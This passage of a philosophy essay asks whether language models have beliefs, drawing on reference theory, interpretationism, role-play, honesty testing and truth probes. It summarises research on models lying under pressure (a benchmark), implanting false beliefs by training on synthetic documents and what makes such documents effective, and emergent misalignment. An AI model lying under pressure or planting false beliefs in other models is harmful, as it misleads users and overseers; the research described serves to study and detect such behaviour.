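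Mandelkern and Linzen also use Putnam's example of a speaker who, like the man in Berg's objection to Warren, can't tell elms from beeches. If he points at an elm and says "This is a beech", we take him to have said something false. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that the standard lies outside the speaker, which Berg objected to. If they are right, a model that calls a fox a dog has given a false answer, no matter how many foxes it would call dogs, because "dog" refers to dogs in the English it learned from. Such an account explains how a word can have the right meaning despite the user's mistakes, which Carnap's definition could not.

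If a model's words refer because it belongs to a community of speakers, we need to say what makes it a member. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that for Kripke, a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do, which a farmer who calls his dog "London" does not. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention might be very slight, like that of a child who uses names correctly but could not explain what a community of speakers is. They leave open whether models have even this slight intention, and don't claim to have a decisive argument that models' words refer. If the intention is necessary, we must know something about a model's mind before we can interpret its answers, so we can't learn what is in its mind from its answers alone.

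Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that words can refer even if the thing that produces them does not intend to refer to anything. Suppose a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy comes from a page whose author was writing about him.

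A model also produces new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald contrast it with a program that prints random words from a collection of texts. Each word might keep its reference, but a string of them would not be a meaningful sentence, even if it looked like one. Language models are different because they produce intelligible text when they learn from intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if they learned from gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this dependence is enough to make the new sentences meaningful.

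If this is right, a sentence can be meaningful and false even if whatever produced it doesn't believe it. A photocopier that copies "Shakespeare was born in 2023" has no false belief about Shakespeare. Anyone who uses the simple rule therefore needs a reason to treat a model's answer differently from a photocopy.

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so the reference can't have come from the training text. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre.

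They connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must be simpler than the alternatives and predict what the system would do in a wide range of circumstances. By this standard, a person who buys coffee wants coffee, but a falling apple does not want to reach the ground, since gravity explains its fall just as simply and predicts more. If attributing an intention to the model best explains the use of "Marion Starlight", interpretationists should think the model has that intention.

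Someone could reply that the reference comes from a human, perhaps the prompt's writer or the answer's reader. Lederman and Mahowald answer the first suggestion by imagining that a random process produces the same prompt. The name would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although nobody intended anything. They find the appeal to readers more promising but doubt that it can distinguish the model's text from letters the wind has blown into sand, since a reader could understand both. They present only one such conversation and say that much more work is needed to find out how reliably models can do this.

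### Belief as a whole profile

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account on which to believe something is to match, closely enough, a profile of dispositions that we associate with the belief. Someone who believes that the vet is married is disposed to say so if asked, but also to address an invitation to the vet and his wife, to infer that he isn't a bachelor, and to feel surprised on hearing that he lives alone. Someone who lies about the vet's marriage isn't disposed to say that the vet is married, but still believes it because he matches the rest of the profile.

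People can also match a profile only partly. A man may sincerely say that his neighbour's dog is harmless, yet cross the road whenever he sees it. Schwitzgebel would not insist that the man either believes this or doesn't. Once we have described what the man is disposed to say, do and feel, there may be no further fact about whether he believes it.

Karl's mistake about the fox fits this account. At dusk he is disposed to call the animal a "Hund", whistle to it, and look for its owner, so he matches the profile for believing that it is a dog. But Schwitzgebel does not try to describe the profile without intentional terms. For example, Karl looks for an owner only if he believes that dogs usually have owners. The profile also includes inferences and feelings, whereas behaviourists wanted to include only what an observer can record. We can therefore use the account to decide what to look for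 when we ask whether someone has a belief, but it does not challenge Brentano's thesis.

A language model can match more of a belief's profile than one might expect. It can draw inferences from what it has told us and, with tools such as email, it can act. Suppose the practice's chatbot also organises the staff party. It tells clients that Dr Newton is single, but orders a place card for his wife. It then matches part of the profile for believing that he is married. The order is a better guide to this belief than the answer, because the chatbot was probably following an instruction when it told clients he was single. A model's answers and orders are weak evidence, though, of whether it can feel surprise. Anyone who cares mainly about predicting what a model will do can ignore feelings, but those who count them as essential will say that models have at most part of any belief.

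### Playing a part

A model can convincingly answer as if it held a belief that nobody would attribute to it. If someone asks it to play a physician of 1665, it may say that bad air causes plague, infer that people should burn herbs in the streets, and advise a patient to leave London. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we regard models as playing roles. Critics can use this idea to argue that the ordinary, helpful chatbot is also only a character, so its answers are evidence about the character and not about the model.

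An investigator can test whether the physician's answers belong to a role by telling the model to stop playing and asking what causes plague. If it now answers that a bacterium does, the earlier answers belonged to the role. But this test only compares the physician with the chatbot, so it doesn't show that the chatbot isn't also a role. We can distinguish an actor from Hamlet by what the actor does when he isn't acting. A model may have no equivalent, since everything it writes continues some text in some voice.

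An interpretationist can reply that it doesn't matter what we call the chatbot's voice, provided that attributing beliefs explains what the model does across many conversations. Even the physician's lines are evidence that the model has information about seventeenth-century medicine, because it could not play him well without it. This seems a fair reply for beliefs that stay the same whatever part the model plays, but it is less persuasive for states that belong to a single conversation. For example, to test whether GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre before it gave the first clue about Marion Starlight, one could return to an early point in the conversation, when the clues still fit several revolutionaries, and ask many times who she is. If the answers name different people, the model had not yet chosen anyone at that point, although a reader would have thought it was keeping a secret.

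### Asking again in other words

A model that believes something should give consistent answers to different phrasings of a question. If it answers yes to "Does the vet have a wife?", it should answer no to "Is the vet single?" Investigators can therefore ask for the same fact in many wordings and several languages, and treat an answer that changes as weak evidence of belief.

But the answers may also vary because the model takes a name to refer to different people in different conversations. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so even the same wording can get different answers. Suppose the client asks her question about Isaac Newton in 100 conversations and gets 90 noes and 10 yeses. The model may have taken the name to be the physicist's in 90 conversations and the vet's in 10, and had no doubts about either man. In that case, she might get 100 yeses if she added "the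 vet" to her question. The 90 noes therefore don't establish that the model is 90 per cent confident that the vet has never been married.

Consistent answers can also mislead. If a question about a vet named Isaac Newton identifies him only by name, a model that always takes the name to mean the physicist will answer no, whatever the wording or language. The investigator has to identify the man differently, for example as the vet who treated her cat on Tuesday. If the model answers yes in English and no in German, it may be like Kripke's Pierre, with information under one name that it has not connected with the other. In that case, the inconsistency is no reason to deny that the model has any belief, but it makes it hard to say which belief it has.

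### Neutral questions and pressure to lie

If a model gives one answer when nothing is at stake and another when it has a reason to deceive, the first seems the better guide to what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of honesty on this idea in *The MASK Benchmark*. They argue that many tests that claim to measure honesty instead measure accuracy, or whether the model's beliefs are correct. They first elicit the model's beliefs, then check whether it contradicts them under pressure.

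The vet example shows that a chatbot can be honest without being accurate, or the reverse. Suppose Dr Newton is married, but the staff file is out of date, so the chatbot says he is single when asked a neutral question. It says the same when the practice would like clients to think so. The chatbot is honest but inaccurate. If it instead answers the neutral question by saying that he is married, but tells clients that he is single, it is accurate but dishonest. A test based only on what it told clients would count both cases as the same error.

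The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples written or selected by hand. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes its six categories. In some, the pressure comes from a situation that makes a well-known fact inconvenient. In others, the model has to continue a half-finished text that contains falsehoods, or choose whether to repeat a falsehood it has already told. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most of the leading models of the time did well on tests of truthfulness but had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure.

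Comparing neutral and pressured answers improves on the simple rule because it can detect when a model says something that contradicts its beliefs. But the comparison still applies that rule to the neutral answer, so if the model misunderstands the neutral question, or takes it to be about the wrong person, the benchmark credits it with a belief it doesn't have. One category has no neutral question because the model's instructions state the relevant facts, and the benchmark assumes that the model accepts them. That assumption is probably safe for a plain statement such as "Dr Newton is married".

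The pressure may also change what the question is about. A prompt that casts the model as a press officer for an invented company supplies names, a setting and a purpose that the neutral question lacked. If the model treats the situation as fiction, its false statement is no more a lie than the actor's lines. If the new setting makes it think of a different person with the same name, it has not contradicted its answer to the neutral question. Some contradictions counted as lies may therefore be role play or mistaken identification. An investigator could look for these cases by asking the model afterward whom it was talking about and whether it took the situation to be real.

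### Implanted facts

Researchers can also study a belief that they have deliberately given a model. They write, or have another model write, many documents that treat a false claim as true, and train the model further on them. *Believe It or Not* examines how deeply models believe facts implanted this way. With this method, an investigator knows where the wrong answer came from, which she rarely does with an ordinary error.

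*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested which features make the documents effective. The researchers began with poor documents that contradicted the imaginary world in which the claim was true, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". They then had the language model Claude revise the documents, improving a different feature each time. Making the documents consistent with the imaginary world helped substantially, as did stating the claim more directly. Making them look realistic mattered much less. In another experiment, the researchers varied whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. This had little effect on how strongly the model took up the claim.

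A careful person who saw "[Name Here]" in a document would start to doubt the rest of it, and would trust a well-known institute more than an anonymous page. We expect believers to care where information comes from, so these results give some reason to think that a model acquires beliefs rather differently from a careful reader. The model may still have the belief afterwards, since people also come to believe things they have merely heard often, from sources they have forgotten.

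The method could be applied directly to Chisholm's problem. Suppose researchers trained a model on documents that say foxes are a breed of dog, and it then said that a fox is a dog. The researchers would know that the training caused this answer, but not whether it had given the model a false belief about foxes or a wider use of the word "dog". They could ask questions that avoid the word, such as whether red foxes and poodles belong to the same species. If the model answered yes, the training would have changed what it believes about foxes. If it answered no, and still described foxes as zoologists do, it would seem to have learned only a new use of the word. If it answered yes in some conversations and no in others, its answers would partly fit both interpretations and might not settle the question.

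## Reading a language model's beliefs from its internal states

Carnap could apply structure analysis, his method of calculating responses from a system's internal make-up, only to an imaginary robot, Karl. In 1974 Lewis set a similar task for a man he also called Karl. The task was to work out what Karl believes, desires and means from all the facts about him as a physical system. Lewis did not think anyone could do this in real life, because nobody knows enough about another person's brain. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the task is more realistic for AI systems. Researchers who have a model's files can read every number in it, observe its internal states as it processes a question, change something and run it again.

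But a blueprint that predicts every response also predicts the mistaken ones, such as the robot's answer about the fox at dusk. It would predict the chatbot's "no" about Isaac Newton's marriage too, but the prediction wouldn't show whether the chatbot had misunderstood, held a false belief or lied.

The blueprint shows the steps between question and answer, which behaviour doesn't. Suppose two robots both say "dog" when someone shows them a fox at dusk. In the first, the fox produces the same inner state that dogs produce, which leads to the word "dog". In the second, the fox produces the state that foxes produce by day, but that state, like the one dogs produce, is wired to the word "dog". It is natural to conclude that the first robot mistook the fox for a dog, and that the second recognised the fox but uses "dog" for both animals.

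This conclusion depends on how we label the states. As with the toy theory about Karl, a rival could give the first robot's state the contrived label "a dog seen close up or a fox seen at dusk", and under that label the robot has made no mistake. So structure analysis helps only if we can interpret some state as representing what the system takes the object to be.

### Training a probe

Researchers have mostly looked for a simpler state, one that marks a sentence as true or false, and their usual tool is a probe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain how it works in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in a series of stages called layers. In the usual kind of model, information passes only from earlier words to later ones, so when the model reads "The earth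 is round", only the activations for "round" can reflect the whole sentence. A probe therefore usually gets the last word's activations at one chosen layer, and never the sentence itself.

The simplest kind of probe is a weighted sum. If **a** is the list of activations, it calculates

p = σ(**w** · **a** + b),

where **w** is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researcher runs the model on many statements labelled true or false, and a computer adjusts **w** and b until p is close to 1 for the true ones and close to 0 for the false ones. If one thinks of the activations as a point in space, **w** is a direction in that space, which is why researchers speak of a "truth direction". They then test the probe on statements that they didn't use in training, preferably about a different subject.

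Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in 2023, using small neural networks as probes instead of a single weighted sum. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false), and tested each probe, with good results, on a subject left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the method on Meta's LLaMA 30b with one more set of statements, and their probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of the statements correctly, depending on the subject.

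Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. They gave the model pairs of statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe's outputs for a pair are p⁺ and p⁻, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, but the second term would then be 0.25. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 make the first term 0 and the second only 0.0025. The method was often more than 80 per cent accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a statement as true internally and still output that it is false. But accuracy was only 62 per cent on the one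 tested model with the design now usual in chatbots.

### What happened when researchers added "not"

When Levinstein and Herrmann negated a set of scientific statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their probes' accuracy in classifying them fell from 81 to 83 per cent to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. They then trained new probes on all the original statements and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes classified between 53 and 60 per cent of the negated scientific statements correctly.

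The method without labels did no better. The probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, where 50 is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probes had detected the word "not", which satisfies the formula because exactly one sentence in each pair contains it.

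The result below 50 per cent is odd, because a probe that had found nothing at all should score about 50. Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed a model of the activations in 2024 that would explain it. They suggested that a model has two relevant directions, one for truth in general (**t**_G) and one whose role is reversed by negation (**t**_P):

**a** = **μ** + τ**t**_G + τp**t**_P.

Here **μ** is the average for sentences of that type, τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. Suppose, for illustration, that **μ** is zero, **t**_G is (1, 0) and **t**_P is (0, 2). If a researcher trains a probe only on sentences without "not", the best direction is **t**_G + **t**_P, which is (1, 2).

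| Sentence | Activations | Score along (1, 2) | Score along **t**_G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true, without "not" | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| false, without "not" | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| true, with "not" | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| false, with "not" | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe classifies every sentence without "not" correctly and every sentence with "not" wrongly. This reversal occurs whenever **t**_P is longer than **t**_G. A probe that uses **t**_G alone classifies all four sentences correctly, but the researcher has to include negated sentences in the training data to find that direction. *Truth is universal*, the group's post about this work, reports 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements.

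Later results are mixed. *Social Priors* (2026) found a general truth direction in one model, Qwen3-32B, and used it unchanged as a probe in 15 models. Given a random true statement and a random false one, the probe scored the true one higher 94 to 100 per cent of the time. But when the threshold was set to accept only 1 per cent of false statements, the probe typically recognised just half of the true ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have clearer ones, especially where negation is involved.

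Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They tested 16 models and concluded that the common methods don't find a direction that reliably carries over to new material. In some settings, asking the model directly worked better. They also found that models don't represent falsehood as the mirror image of truth, and that models have a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false. A probe with a single scale from false to true can't capture this third signal, which resembles the abstentions of Carnap's robot.

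### True, or widely believed

A probe that handles negation perfectly might still be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have fitted their training statements about as well as truth, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by most Westerners". This is the disjunction problem again, since the probe might give a high reading for both truths and textbook errors.

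More statements of the same sort won't help separate truth from common opinion, for a reason that also applied to Karl. A researcher can label a statement only if its truth is settled, and settled truths are mostly ones that people believe and textbooks repeat. Labels can even make the problem worse. In Azaria and Mitchell's data, the statement that humans have five senses is labeled true. Most people say this, but it is doubtful as biology, and a probe for common opinion would be marked correct for agreeing with it.

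The rules of probability don't help much either. Let P(x) mean that most people believe x. Then for any statement x,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-P(x)) = 1,

because the second expression is just the negation of the first. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the requirement that a claim and its denial add up to 1, and so can a probe that uses almost any other property in place of common belief.

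To separate truth from opinion, researchers need statements on which the two differ, such as popular misconceptions and little-known facts. But if the model shares a misconception, a probe that reads its beliefs should mark the misconception as true, and a researcher who has labelled it false will count this as an error by the probe. Scoring probes by the actual truth therefore penalises an accurate probe when the model is mistaken, which is the kind of case that interested Chisholm.

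In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, for Darwin. They also wrote false statements on the same subjects that the person would have rejected. Since both kinds are false, a difference between them can't be due to truth.

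On the scale used by Sturgeon and colleagues, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each person, after which it identified itself as that person in 98 per cent of tests. The scores of the old beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. They conclude that this kind of role-play is shallow. It does have some effect, because for all 15 characters, the scores of falsehoods the character would have accepted held up better than those of falsehoods he would have rejected.

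If training raised the score for the old beliefs by 0.05, to 0.43, they must have started at about 0.38, more than a third of the way from false to true. The probe may respond partly to what people have often written, and nineteenth-century books often discuss aether. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something like how likely a statement is to appear in text. Alternatively, the model may be less sure that these statements are false than it is about ordinary falsehoods.

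They also tested the models' behaviour by inserting a false claim as the model's own answer, replying "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recording whether the model defended the claim. The model trained on answers given in character did so 14 per cent of the time. Another kind of training, which starts from a written description of the character's outlook and includes the model's reflections on itself in character, raised this to 62 per cent, but the probe's reading moved by only 0.12. They compared this with a model that showed "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. That model defended its false claims slightly less often, 56 per cent of the time, but the probe's reading moved by 0.28 on false statements about historical atrocities. The statements were different, which limits the comparison, but behaviour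 and probe readings can evidently differ as measures of how far a model has come to believe something.

### Conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an inner state should meet, at least to some degree, before we treat it as a belief:

- *accuracy*: what we read from it is mostly correct, on statements about which we expect the model to have true beliefs;
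- *coherence*: a statement and its negation get opposite values, rephrasing makes no difference, and the reading also works for combinations of statements;
- *uniformity*: we can read it in the same way whatever the subject;
- *use*: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

Azaria and Mitchell trained only for accuracy, and Burns only for a form of coherence, but neither criterion was enough. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. If a model represented truth differently for cities and for numbers, it might still have beliefs, but they would be much harder to read.

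Whether the model uses the information a probe reads matters most in the fox example. In their earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man makes excellent forecasts by reversing whatever his uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest by them. A probe could likewise derive correct answers from a model's activations that the model itself doesn't believe or use. Suppose a model calls a photographed fox a dog, and a probe correctly reads "fox" from its activations. The model may have recognised the fox and said the wrong thing. But it may only have registered the narrow muzzle without using it to identify the animal, just as light from Jones's aunt reached his eyes when he failed to recognise her. In that case, the probe derived "fox" from the activations,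 but the model did take the animal for a dog.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and observing how the model's behavior changes. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, while moving its activations along the supposed truth direction. If the model then does systematically worse, that is evidence that it was using this direction to tell true from false. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a full test is harder, because what a system does with a belief depends on its aims. For example, true beliefs are also useful to a system that aims to deceive.

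The accuracy condition also resembles Chisholm's repair of Carnap's definition, which mentioned what Karl believes. It requires us to check the reading on statements about which we expect the model to have *true beliefs*, so we need the notion of belief to choose the test. Herrmann and Levinstein compare their condition to Davidson's principle of charity, and they don't claim to have removed intentional terms.

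### A mistake made on purpose

Chalmers wants to explain what AI systems do by their attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or having the goal of winning a game. He calls this larger programme propositional interpretability. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The ideal result would be a "thought log", a running list of what the system judges and wants, with a degree of confidence for each judgement.

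Chalmers thinks most theories of how an inner state gets its content rely on one or both of two principles. One is that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions (*information*). The other is that it represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour treat it as being about (*use*). Probes rely on information. His best example of a probe that researchers also backed up by use comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white pieces on a grid. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game and then trained probes to read the contents of each square from its activations. Changing the activations so that the probe reads white instead of black on square e4 causes the network to make moves that suit a white piece there.

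Chalmers uses this experiment to show that the network really represents the board. It is also a very clear example of a mistake that can be identified from a network's internal states. The piece on e4 is black, but the network is in the state that normally goes with a white piece there, and it plays as if the piece were white. The experimenters know this because they caused the mistake themselves.

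One can still ask why the state should represent a white piece rather than "a white piece, or a black one after tampering". The information principle can't exclude the second reading unless we decide that tampering isn't one of the relevant conditions. The way the network uses the state gives a better reason to exclude it. The network's moves suit a white piece on e4, not the black piece that is there, so the second reading would make the state true but would not explain why the network plays as it does. This argument seems to merit some confidence, although it assumes that the network is trying to play by the rules. That is easy to grant for a network trained only on Othello, but it is much harder to say which behaviour "suits" a belief when the network is a chatbot, which may be helping, joking or lying.

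### Which Isaac Newton the model has in mind

The vet called Isaac Newton is a harder test for both proposals. Suppose his staff file correctly records that he is married, but the chatbot has taken the client to mean the physicist. A researcher runs a truth probe on "Isaac Newton has been married" and gets "false". The probe has classified thousands of settled statements correctly, and it gives "true" for "Isaac Newton has never been married". The same direction works for chemistry and geography, and moving the activations along that direction changes the chatbot's answer to "yes". The state therefore does well on all four conditions, but the researcher still can't tell from these results which man the chatbot's belief is about.

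Coherence can give her a clue. The statement "The vet who treated the cat on Tuesday has been married" will probably read "true". For the client, this statement and the one about Isaac Newton concern the same man, so the chatbot looks incoherent. But it isn't, just as Pierre wasn't when he said different things about "Londres" and "London". Herrmann and Levinstein want the reading to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning, but applying this test requires already knowing which sentences mean the same *for the model*.

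A thought log that read "Judge: Isaac Newton has never been married" would be no clearer than the answer. Chalmers suggests that a system has a false belief if it consistently gives the same wrong answer, but the vet example shows that it may instead have a true belief about somebody else.

Chalmers also describes work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) that comes closer to what the researcher needs. They used one probe to find the names in a text and another to find the countries. A third, a "binding probe", determined which name the model had connected with which country. Together the probes gave propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The researcher could try the same with names and occupations. If the chatbot connects the name in the client's question with "physicist" and not with "vet", she can tell, before it answers, which person it took the question to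 be about. She could then change the connection to "vet" and see whether the answer becomes yes.

That would show mistaken identification in the model's internal states, more directly than the chatbot's words alone could. But it would not give a definition free of intentional terms. To train the probe for occupations, the researcher needs examples in which she already knows whom the model has in mind, and she will naturally choose ones where it isn't confused. Dretske had the same difficulty with the period in which Karl learned "Hund".

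A model can invent facts about an unknown person without mistaking him for someone else. Suppose a model has an internal signal for familiar names, and normally responds that it doesn't know the person when the signal is weak. If an unknown person's name triggers the signal, the model may invent a career for him. Similarly, a woman who greets a stranger because his face looks familiar hasn't yet taken him for anyone in particular. If the invented career matches that of a real person with a similar name, the model has probably confused the two, but if the career is just typical of people with such names, the model may not have mistaken him for anyone.

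A newer method looks for the concepts a model is ready to put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) argue that models have a privileged set of representations available for report and reasoning, while most of their processing is available for neither. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place this set in a band of the model's intermediate layers. The Anthropic team built a "Jacobian lens" to find the set. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures how each activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, and so picks out the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize".

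This method relies on how the model uses an activation, whereas an ordinary probe relies on the information the activation carries, so the nephew's trick is less of a worry. But the averaging is similar to Chisholm's "more often than not". A label that correctly describes what an activation usually leads to may be wrong in an unusual conversation, and which conversations are usual depends on the sample.

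If the lens showed "physicist" just after the chatbot read the client's question, that would be good but not conclusive evidence that the chatbot had confused her vet with the physicist. "Physicist" is a concept, not a proposition, so it might also be active in a chatbot that had understood the client correctly and was about to add that her vet isn't related to the physicist.
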